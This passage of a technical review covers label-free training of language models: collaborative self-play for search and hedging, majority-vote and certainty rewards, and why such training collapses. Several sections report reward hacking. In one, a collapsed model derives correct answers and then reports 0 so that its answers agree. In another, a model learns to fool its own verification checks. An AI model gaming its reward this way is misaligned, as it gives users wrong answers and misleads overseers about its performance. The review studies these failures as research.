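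The simplified game also leaves out two choices that matter in practice: answering confidently from memory and hedging after a failed search. It gives helpers a reason to search with the right tool, but it doesn't prove that they will learn which of their memories to trust.

### Accuracy and search rates

Eisenstein and colleagues trained Gemma2-9b on BioASQ and on the less popular half of PopQA, as ranked by the dataset's popularity ratings. They also tested it on two datasets left out of training: Natural Questions, which has more questions about well-known subjects, and EntityQuestions, which has more about obscure ones. For every test, they removed the asker and gave a single model one of the two search tools, so the results measure what the model can do without a team.

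Eisenstein and colleagues compared collaborative self-play with three alternatives. The first was the original model with the same prompt and examples. The second was self-play in which the asker could see which helper had sent each reply. The third was action supervision, in which a single model with a search tool answered each training question several times. If the highest-reward rollout ending in an answer had an F1 above 0.5, they trained the model on that rollout. Otherwise, they took the highest-reward rollout ending in a hedge and, if its F1 was below 0.5, trained the model on its actions but not on the guess. Action supervision thus uses explicit labels for confidence and tool use, computed from the reference answers. Because it trains directly for the tested behaviour, Eisenstein and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on calibration in these tasks.

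The table gives F1, with the share of questions on which the model searched in brackets.

| Tool and training | BioASQ | PopQA | Natural Questions | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PubMed** | | | | |
| Prompt only | 0.577 (98%) | 0.112 (98%) | 0.267 (97%) | 0.212 (98%) |
| Self-play | 0.568 (23%) | 0.235 (19%) | 0.377 (10%) | 0.329 (13%) |
| Self-play, helpers named | 0.576 (25%) | 0.234 (9%) | 0.386 (6%) | 0.349 (5%) |
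| Action supervision | 0.568 (18%) | 0.243 (4%) | 0.375 (6%) | 0.332 (6%) |
| **Wikipedia** | | | | |
| Prompt only | 0.423 (97%) | 0.338 (100%) | 0.407 (98%) | 0.521 (99%) |
| Self-play | 0.538 (18%) | 0.321 (48%) | 0.404 (21%) | 0.434 (36%) |
| Self-play, helpers named | 0.537 (14%) | 0.325 (50%) | 0.391 (19%) | 0.449 (34%) |
| Action supervision | 0.542 (14%) | 0.293 (19%) | 0.395 (9%) | 0.373 (13%) |

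The original model searched almost every time, even when its tool was unsuited to the question. Self-play cut the search rate on the two training datasets to between 18% and 48%. F1 rose by more than 0.11 on both datasets when the tool was unsuitable, and fell by 0.009 on BioASQ and 0.017 on PopQA when it was suitable. Search rates fell through the first two rounds of training and in most cases a little further in the third, but the model's choice of when to search stopped improving after the second.

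Part of the gain in F1 probably comes from how the model phrases its answers rather than from how it searches. With Wikipedia, the trained model scored 0.538 on BioASQ, while the original model scored only about 0.41 on biomedical questions without searching, so skipping unhelpful searches is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to phrase answers like those in the dataset, which can raise F1 because F1 measures word overlap. When Berant and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own best direct answers to AmbigQA, F1 on unambiguous questions rose from 35.6 to 39.7, which they attribute to better formatting.

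Eisenstein and colleagues tested the decision to search separately from the quality of the answers. They sorted the test questions by the probability that each trained model gave to searching, searched only for those at the top of the list, and took all the answers from the original model. If a model gives higher probabilities to the questions where searching helps most, the first few searches will raise F1 quickly. This happened with all the trained models on the training datasets, where the original model's ordering was barely better than a random one. On the two unseen datasets, self-play worked better than action supervision.

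On EntityQuestions, self-play did better than action supervision, but its main failure was that it searched too little. With the Wikipedia tool, self-play had an F1 of 0.434 and action supervision 0.373. Self-play searched on 23 more questions out of every hundred, a difference of about 0.26 F1 per extra search, so those searches were well worth making. But the original model, which searched almost every time, scored 0.521. Self-play lost about 0.14 F1 for each search it avoided, which is far too much when the penalty for searching was meant only to break ties. On Natural Questions, with the same tool, it lost less than 0.01 per search avoided.

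Self-play may have generalised better than action supervision because the two methods choose rollouts differently, rather than because of collaboration. Self-play compares the mean rewards of action sequences, while action supervision takes the single rollout with the highest reward. Action supervision therefore selects a lucky answer from memory over an equally correct answer found by searching. If the model recalls a fact one time in ten, ten attempts from memory have a 65% chance of including at least one correct answer. Training on these lucky answers would teach the model to search too little, which is what the action-supervised model does on EntityQuestions. A version of action supervision that chose by mean reward would separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

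### Knowing which answers to trust

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell which of its answers from memory were reliable. They turned off search, ranked the questions by the probability the model gave to "answer" rather than "hedge", and measured the F1 of the original model's answers to the top 10%, 20% and so on. On the training datasets, action supervision gave the best ranking, with self-play slightly behind, and both did much better than the original model. On the unseen datasets, self-play was again slightly behind action supervision, and its lead over the original model was smaller.

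Eisenstein and colleagues call this property calibration, but this report calls it selective prediction, because their test measures only how the model ranks its answers. They don't report expected calibration error, so their results can't be compared directly with RLCR's.

The improvement in this ability is somewhat surprising because the helpers have identical memories, and Eisenstein and colleagues had warned that a model might not learn from the game which helper to trust. It may have improved because a helper still gains by marking a good memory as an answer when the other helper's search turns up something misleading. The asker then has a reason to consider the memory instead of automatically taking the search result.

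### What happens when the asker knows the helpers

The version with named helpers tests whether the marks improve because the asker depends on them. Eisenstein and colleagues changed one detail, adding "wiki" or "pubmed" to each reply the asker receives. An asker that sees these names can learn to trust the PubMed helper on biology and the Wikipedia helper on most other subjects, whatever marks their replies carry. Inaccurate marks then have little effect on the team's reward, so training does little to teach the helpers to reserve hedges for weak answers.

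The results matched this prediction. With named helpers, the model became much worse at ranking its answers from memory, on both familiar and unseen datasets. The ranking improved over the first two rounds of training without names, but was much less stable with them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the asker learned in the first round to rely on the names. The marks would then have been less closely tied to the reward in the second round, so the chosen rollouts contained poorer examples of when to hedge.

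Since so little else changed, this is the strongest evidence that the structure of the game teaches the model to hedge. F1 and search rates with named helpers were similar to those with anonymous helpers, and sometimes better. On EntityQuestions with the Wikipedia tool, for example, F1 was 0.449 with names and 0.434 without. A developer who watched only these figures would have missed the failure and preferred the version that hedges badly. Even without names, the asker might learn to identify a helper from its replies if it wrote in a recognisable style, with much the same effect.

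### Limits and later work

Eisenstein and colleagues tested one nine-billion-parameter model on short factual questions. The helpers passed the user's question to the search engine word for word, though a better query might have found better passages. Search was the only tool, and a fixed program decided which copy of the model acted next. They last revised the paper in August 2025, for the Conference on Language Modeling. Later work has altered the game instead of repeating the experiment, so the main results still rest on this one study.

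A helper in the game has only two marks for its replies. Suppose that one helper is 95% likely to be right, the other is 60% likely to be right, and both mark their replies as answers. An asker that flips a coin between conflicting replies has an average chance of 77.5% of being right, but one that sees the two probabilities can choose the better reply. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had agents with different private information solve a maze together. Agents that exchanged probabilities did better than agents that exchanged only their proposed moves, as long as the probabilities remained calibrated.

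In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) train agents to send such probabilities. One agent answers part of a problem and passes its answer to the next, along with its stated chance of being right. Its training combines a reward for correctness, a Brier-type reward for its confidence, and a loss that adjusts the probability directly. On questions that combine several facts, working in sequence helped untrained agents but not agents trained only for correct answers. On MuSiQue, one set of such questions, two untrained agents got about 30% right, compared with 25% for a single one. After training for correct answers, a pair that didn't pass on confidence got 43.3% right and a single agent got 47.3%. The trained pair was also less accurate than the trained single agent on two other such datasets. Fan and colleagues report that passing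 on trained confidence raised accuracy above that of both the trained pair and the trained single agent. This approach needs more labels than collaborative self-play, because every agent's answer has to be marked right or wrong, including the intermediate ones that Eisenstein and colleagues leave unscored.

A single team reward also makes it hard to tell which player deserves the credit. If a helper gives a poor reply and the asker ignores it, the team can still earn a high reward, and the poor reply becomes a training example with the rest. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a more precise method in which one model again plays every part. At each point in a conversation, the model writes 16 alternative messages, and a program scores them all against the same preceding conversation, so differences in score come from the message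 and not from what the other players did. The method also scores the agents' private answers separately from what they tell one another.

The search penalty, δ, is also fixed. A model trained with δ at 0.02 learns a search policy for that value, but a user paying for each search may want fewer searches than a user checking a medical question. Berant and colleagues address the equivalent problem for clarifying questions by stating the penalties in the prompt and varying them during training. On AmbigQA, as the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20 points of F1, the share of conversations in which their model asked a question fell from 55% to 18%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that they prompted but didn't train, asked more often as the penalty rose, going from 24% to 50%. They suggest the same technique for controlling tool use. Their method still relies on annotation, since every ambiguous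 question needs a list of its possible meanings and a reference answer for each.

The original game is also very short, with one question to the helpers and one reply from each. Longer conversations might let the asker challenge a doubtful reply, but current models may not make good use of them. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested models in games where each player holds private information. The models often did no better over several turns than when one player summarised what it knew and the other acted at once, even though there was substantial room for improvement.

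Eisenstein and colleagues did not test collaborative self-play on tasks without a validator, which is a way to check the final answer. The game needs a validator to score each rollout, choose between sequences of actions, and drop questions the team can't answer. They also used reference answers before training to confirm that the two search tools complemented each other. A developer could reward the helpers for agreement instead of correctness, but helpers with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes.

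## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

A developer without reference answers can still check whether a model answers a question the same way each time. Models tend to be right more often when their answers agree, so agreement is a plausible substitute for correctness as a reward. The simplest version uses only one model and no tools. The model answers a question many times, and training treats its most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct even though no one has checked it.

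### Voting for a pseudo-label

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning because the model is trained on the test questions, without their answers. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and counts them.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The program picks 32 of the 64 answers for training and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
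5. The update makes the matching answers more probable, and the next round takes its votes from the updated model.

Suppose a model without a search tool answers the Eiffel Tower question 15 times, saying "Australia" nine times and "Forges de Pompey" six times. "Australia" is the majority answer and becomes the pseudo-label, so the six correct answers receive no reward.

The reward uses no reference answers, but the program must recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for paragraphs. Zuo and colleagues found that training could succeed or fail depending on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, and the number of passes through the questions. A developer who chooses these settings by accuracy needs reference answers. In the failed runs Zuo and colleagues describe, however, the model's uncertainty never fell, which a developer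 can see without labels.

### Rewards for certainty

A second family of rewards doesn't compare answers. It measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are while it writes. At each step t, the model assigns a probability π_t(v) to every token v (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. For an answer of T tokens, two common rewards are

negative entropy: r = −(1/T) Σ_t H(π_t), where H(π_t) = −Σ_v π_t(v) ln π_t(v)

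self-certainty: r = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U‖π_t), where KL(U‖π_t) = Σ_v U(v) ln[U(v)/π_t(v)]

and U gives every token the same probability. Both rewards rise as the model puts more probability on a single token. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a single step would earn the following.

| Probabilities | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.33 | 0.51 |
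| 99% and 1% | −0.06 | 1.61 |

These rewards need no vote, so a developer can use them on free text. They seem to work less well than voting where both are possible. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the same models, and the table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

| Model | Untrained | Self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
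| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.5% | 28.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9% | 37.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6% | 52.1% | 58.2% |

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative entropy as the reward. It reports that the method improves results on maths and science questions but does not match training on reference answers.

### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues achieved large gains in maths with majority voting. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, its accuracy during training stayed close to that of the same model trained on the test set's reference answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

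*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) made a stricter comparison by testing the same model on competition problems it hadn't trained on. When the model trained with the agreement reward on the MATH dataset or on older AIME problems, its best accuracy matched that of training on reference answers, within statistical error. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance of training on reference answers. In all three cases, the model's best accuracy was about double its accuracy before training.

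Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. Before training, the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. If mathematical ability were its only limit, it should have done best on the easiest problems, so it may often have failed to finish its answers or format them properly. After training, its answers to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long, and 71.2% of them were right. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists another possible source of such gains, contamination, in which the test questions appeared in the model's earlier training data.

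The method can seem to work even when the votes are mostly wrong. On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues found that 37% of the first pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. They call the reason a "lucky hit". Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving one wrong answer twice, the right answer once, and seven other wrong answers once each. The repeated answer becomes the pseudo-label. The seven other wrong answers earn 0, as they should, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

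Reward accuracy overstates how useful the rewards are in this case, because the only two answers that earn a reward are both wrong, so training on this question moves the model towards a mistake. Lucky hits also require varied wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong pseudo-label makes every reward wrong.

### How training sharpens the model's first preference

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the later failures by sharpening, in which training moves probability towards the answers a model already favours. They start from a standard objective, which is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results to add up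 to 1. If the answer that wins the vote has probability p, its new probability is

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. In a vote among 15 samples, the wrong answer wins if it gets at least eight votes, which happens about 79% of the time. When β is 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
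|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After one update | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| After two updates | 0.99 | 0.01 |

After the first update, the right answer would win fewer than one vote in 100,000. If the right answer had won the first vote, which happens 21% of the time, the same formula would have raised its probability to 0.83. But a real training step moves the model only part of the way to the formula's result, so the outcome depends on many votes, and the wrong answer wins most of them.

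He and colleagues prove that the probability of the favoured answer approaches 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and each step makes it more probable. The proof doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

The second update in the example measures distance from the already updated model. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, the probability of the wrong answer would stop at 0.92. But penalties used in practice can be far weaker than the one in the example. Shafayat and colleagues set theirs to 0.001, which by the formula moves the stopping point almost exactly to 1.

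To see sharpening on individual problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems one at a time, with a certainty reward. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. For 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident in this answer without changing whether it was right. For the other three, the answer went from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

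Sharpening a model's answers to one question can still help it answer others. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each alone. The model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on went from wrong to right, apparently because it already leaned towards the right answers.

### Why more samples can't fix a wrong majority

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a majority vote can be wrong. The error is systematic if the answer the model gives most often is wrong, and it is a sampling error if that answer is right but loses a particular vote by chance. With two possible answers, drawing more samples makes systematic errors more likely and sampling errors less likely.

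| Probability of the right answer | Vote is wrong, 15 samples | Vote is wrong, 63 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 79% | 95% |

Taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer, so the vote becomes less accurate on questions where that answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer generally can't identify these questions without outside information, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. This seriously limits the method on hard questions that lack reference answers, where the model's most probable answer is most likely to be wrong.

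### Right answers lost during training

Majority-vote training can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on many problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem as they trained three small models this way, using reference answers only for the analysis. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, and training mainly made them more consistent on those. They learned to solve only 0.7% of the problems from scratch. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, which the models could solve to some extent at the start.

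The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the problems and learned to solve 0.2%, even though its average accuracy rose. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%. It solved most of the problems reliably from the start, so its votes were usually right.

Lin and colleagues found that right answers disappeared early in training on the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B got worse at or never solved. On these problems, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the right one rarely came back, because the model hardly ever produced it and training could not reward an answer that didn't appear.

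Lin and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no reference answers. The flip rate is the share of questions whose winning answer changes from one training step to the next. It is high while answers are still competing and falls once one has won. Accuracy tended to drop only after the flip rate had fallen. But a falling flip rate isn't enough to show that accuracy will drop, since it also falls when the right answer wins.

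### What sharpening does to calibration

Sharpening can raise a model's accuracy while making its calibration much worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On every question it gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the more common answer is right on 60 of the questions. If the model's confidence in an answer is the share of samples that give it, this model is perfectly calibrated. Sharpening then raises the share of the more common answer to 100% on every question.

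| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sampled answer | 52% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 40 points |
| Brier loss | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Accuracy rises because the model now gives the correct answer every time on the 60 questions where that was already its most common answer. On the other 40, it gives the same wrong answer every time, so its answers no longer show any uncertainty. Selective prediction also gets worse, because questions whose most common answers began with shares of 90% and 60% both end at 100%.

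This example estimates confidence by repeated sampling. A model that states its confidence as a percentage might behave differently, since the vote reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. But for the same reason, the reward wouldn't correct a model that overstates its confidence.

The main experiments with majority voting measure accuracy, agreement and entropy rather than calibration error, so the evidence on calibration comes from related methods. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier trains on some labelled examples and on its own pseudo-labels for the rest. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) found that this made classifiers better at telling the classes apart but less well calibrated. Ma and colleagues argue that when language models are trained on reference answers, rewarding only correctness pushes a model to put all its probability on one line of reasoning, because keeping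 alternatives earns no extra reward. A reward for agreement should concentrate probability just as strongly, including on wrong answers.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* is more optimistic. It acknowledges that overconfidence can make its entropy reward fail catastrophically, but describes the model as well calibrated overall because its confidence correlates with accuracy. However, a correlation shows only that the model's confidence is useful for ranking its answers, not that the model is calibrated.

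### How training collapses

Sharpening alone would lock in the answer the model gave most often to each question at the start of training, but long runs on large datasets have a worse effect. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the DAPO dataset, accuracy on the test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree.

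*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model worked out the right amount, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a turning wheel, after deriving the correct formula. The model could still do the calculations but had learned not to report the results. All of its samples gave 0, so they agreed and each earned the full reward.

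He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five different rewards and tuned the settings for each. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training on reference answers. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, in ways that depended on the reward. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

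- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly.
- A reward for the total probability of the answer led to very short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total probability of 0.35, but a hundred such tokens have one of only 0.00003.
- Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average.

### What predicts collapse

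In these experiments, whether the model collapses depends most on the number of training problems. He et al. trained the same model on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, for 600 steps per run. The model stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

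Their explanation is that when there are only a few questions, a model can settle on an answer to each one separately without changing much else. After 600 steps, a model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original model as one trained on 512. An extreme test used 32 problems on which almost every first vote was wrong. The model became steadily more committed to its wrong answers, but its accuracy on other maths problems still improved.

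Small datasets therefore protect a model's general ability, but not its calibration on the training questions. With 32 problems, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy didn't drop, but by the end the model gave only one distinct response to nearly every problem, so its agreement no longer showed which answers were doubtful.

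Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical account of why size matters. The questions share the model's weights, and some changes to the weights move all the answers in the same direction, such as a general preference for answering 0. In Ding's model, each of N questions has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one of them are

z_i = u_i + λv.

Here u_i is specific to question i, v is shared by all the questions, and λ is the strength of the shared part. With N questions, each receives 1/N of the training, so u_i changes more slowly as the dataset grows. Every question updates v, so its rate of change doesn't depend on N. A larger dataset therefore gives a small accidental push towards one answer more time to grow before the individual questions settle.

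Whether the push grows also depends on how sure the model is. With three samples per vote, voting moves a question whose favoured answer has probability p towards that answer at an average rate proportional to F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This rate is highest, at 0.096, when p is about 79%. Below that level, a small shared push strengthens itself, and above it, the push fades. Collapse begins at roughly

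N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[0.096/F(p)])

questions, where δ is the size of the first accidental push. Take λ as 0.1 and δ as 0.01, chosen only for illustration. If the model starts at 62% on each question, collapse begins at about 900 questions. If it starts at 70%, it begins at about 3,400. In this simple model, starting above 79% prevents collapse at any size.

Ding tested the theory in simulations and by training a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse. But the theory ranked runs by risk better than it predicted how often they would collapse, partly because the links between questions changed during training. Measuring λ and δ for a large language model would be hard, so the formula is more useful for explaining a pattern than for setting a safe size.

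The starting model and the difficulty of the problems also matter in practice. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a version already trained on worked reasoning stayed stable. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse earlier on the harder DAPO problems than on MATH.

He and colleagues turn this pattern into a test for choosing which model to train. They train each candidate by majority vote and record the step at which the share of correct rewards falls below 1%. Models that reached this step later gained more from later training on reference answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all the models in full. Finding the step requires reference answers, because He and colleagues count a reward as correct when it matches the one the reference answer would have given, although they say the test needs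 none.

### Proposed remedies

The most dependable remedy is to stop training early, using a small set of labeled problems to decide when. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with reference answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step. The reward still uses no reference answers, but the method is no longer label-free. Stopping early also does not help on questions where the model has already settled on a wrong answer.

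Two other remedies from the same study need no labels. The first uses the original model's votes as pseudo-labels that stay fixed throughout training. The model can then no longer raise its reward by changing the vote, and training was much more stable, with similar accuracy. The second trains the model only on the third of the problems on which its answers agreed most. This delayed collapse long enough for accuracy to keep improving over three passes through the data, and it reached about the level of training on the whole set with reference answers. Neither remedy removes the systematic errors. The second also drops the questions on which the model is least sure, which matter most for teaching it when to hedge.

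Rewording the question makes the model's votes a little more independent. It can expose an error that depends on the phrasing, but not one that the model repeats however the question is worded. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses the answers to a reworded question to reward answers to the original, and vice versa. Training stayed stable on MATH and DAPO, where three rewards based on a single wording all collapsed. On the small test sets in *Beyond Majority Voting*, where collapse is less of a danger, the method was less accurate than plain voting (52.5% compared with 58.2% for Qwen3-8B). *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several versions of each question and holds a joint vote across them. Compared with plain voting, this raised average accuracy by about six points for Qwen3-1.7B and by less than three for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper also reports beating models trained on large labelled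 datasets, but the comparison is uneven because only its own model had trained on the test questions.

Other remedies change how the votes count. SCOPE, from *Beyond Majority Voting*, weights each vote by the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning, so two high-confidence answers can outvote three low-confidence ones. It also splits the samples into groups with separate pseudo-labels, so more than one answer can be rewarded. TTRL-Guard, by Lin and colleagues, uses the flip rate in three ways. It shrinks the rewards while the winning answer is still changing, gives a small reward to common answers that lost the vote, and often skips questions on which one answer has come to dominate after competing with others. Lin and colleagues compared the average accuracy of these methods on four sets of maths problems.

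| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard also reduced the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse, from 60.2% to 28.0%. That matters more here than its gains in average accuracy, some of which are fragile. Its largest headline gain, a 54% relative improvement on AIME 2025, is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1% on 30 problems, which means solving between two and three more.

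Wang and colleagues, who separated the two kinds of voting error, try to reduce only sampling error. Their method trains more cautiously on questions with a close vote, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding only answers with strong agreement and adding negative labels for unlikely ones. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes basing the reward on all the answers, not only the winning one. None of these changes gives the model new information about which answer is correct, so a confident, consistent mistake can still earn a high reward.

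Ding's remedy adds a bonus when answers vary across a batch of different questions, which removes the incentive to answer 0 every time. In the small Transformer, the bonus stopped this form of collapse, but the network then collapsed along another shared direction and still lost accuracy.

A separate check can catch wrong answers that the model agrees on. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the votes. He et al. instead had the model check its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and used its verdicts as the reward. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The rewards became less accurate for about 200 steps as the model found ways to fool its own checks, and then recovered. The score of an instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60% to more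 than 80%. Factual questions are rarely this easy to check, since recalling where the ironworks was and confirming it from memory draw on the same knowledge.

### Agreement in the collaborative game

A developer could remove the reference answers from collaborative self-play, the game with an asker and two helpers, by rewarding the helpers whenever their replies match. The following is a thought experiment based on the game's rules, not a measured result.

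Both helpers have the same weights, so they may recall the same wrong answer. Suppose both recall "Australia" when asked where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. Both have a tool that could find the right answer, but each search carries a penalty of 0.02, as before.

| What the helpers do | Reward for correctness | Reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both guess "Australia" | 0 | 1.00 |
| One searches and finds the ironworks, the other guesses | 0.98 | −0.02 |
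| Both search and find the ironworks | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The original payoffs favour one helper searching while the other hedges. When the helpers are rewarded for agreement instead, this becomes the worst outcome, because the answer of the helper that finds the truth no longer matches the other's. Two helpers that make the same guess earn the full reward without searching, and neither can gain by searching alone, so guessing is an equilibrium. Searching together is also an equilibrium, but its payoff is lower. Removing the penalty for searching would only make the two equilibria equally good.

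Early in training, searching might still earn more reward on average than guessing. If the helpers' guesses match on 30% of questions and their searches on 60%, the average reward is 0.56 when they search together and 0.30 when they guess. But training would favour guessing on questions where the guesses already match. As the model became more consistent, guessing would earn more reward than searching on a growing share of questions, until the helpers stopped searching.

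The developer could instead reward each team for giving the most common final answer among all 32 rollouts for the question. Suppose the helpers don't search in 24 rollouts, and 22 of these end in "Australia". In each of the other eight, one helper searches, and six end in the right answer and two in "Australia". "Australia" wins the vote by 24 to eight. Rollouts without a search then earn 0.92 on average, and those with a search earn 0.23. With a reference answer, they would have earned 0.08 and 0.73. If most rollouts had included a search, the right answer could have won. Gemma2-9b searched almost every time before training, so the early votes might often be right. But each search that training removed would make the vote depend more on memory.

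Hedging would also become pointless, because when two replies match, the asker has nothing to choose between, and the team gets the same reward whether the helpers marked "Australia" as an answer or as a hedge.

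## Labelling a whole set of questions coherently

Majority voting treats each question separately, so it can't use a model's answers to other questions to catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which labels a whole set of questions together. ICM searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that a model can easily predict from one another. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these labels as if they were reference labels.

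ICM takes a list of claims, such as "The iron for the Eiffel Tower came from the Forges de Pompey", and assigns a label to each. These labels could help teach calibration and tool use, because developers compute both confidence labels and tool labels by marking a model's answers right or wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether the labels teach a model to judge claims and compare replies accurately, but didn't try using them to teach calibration or tool use.

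### Scoring a set of labels

For a set D of claims x_i with labels y_i, the score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D), where P(D) = Σ_i ln P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled claims).

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute each term, a program puts all the other claims and their labels into the model's prompt and records the probability the model gives to y_i. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

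The developer has to supply the rules for what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different final answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and neither can the statements "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four comparisons like these.

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
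4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table scores four of the 16 possible sets of labels. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with. Each contradictory pair counts twice, once in each order.

| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
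| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first three sets contain no contradictions. The first scores best because it fits the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second reverses that meaning, so its labels are harder for the model to predict.

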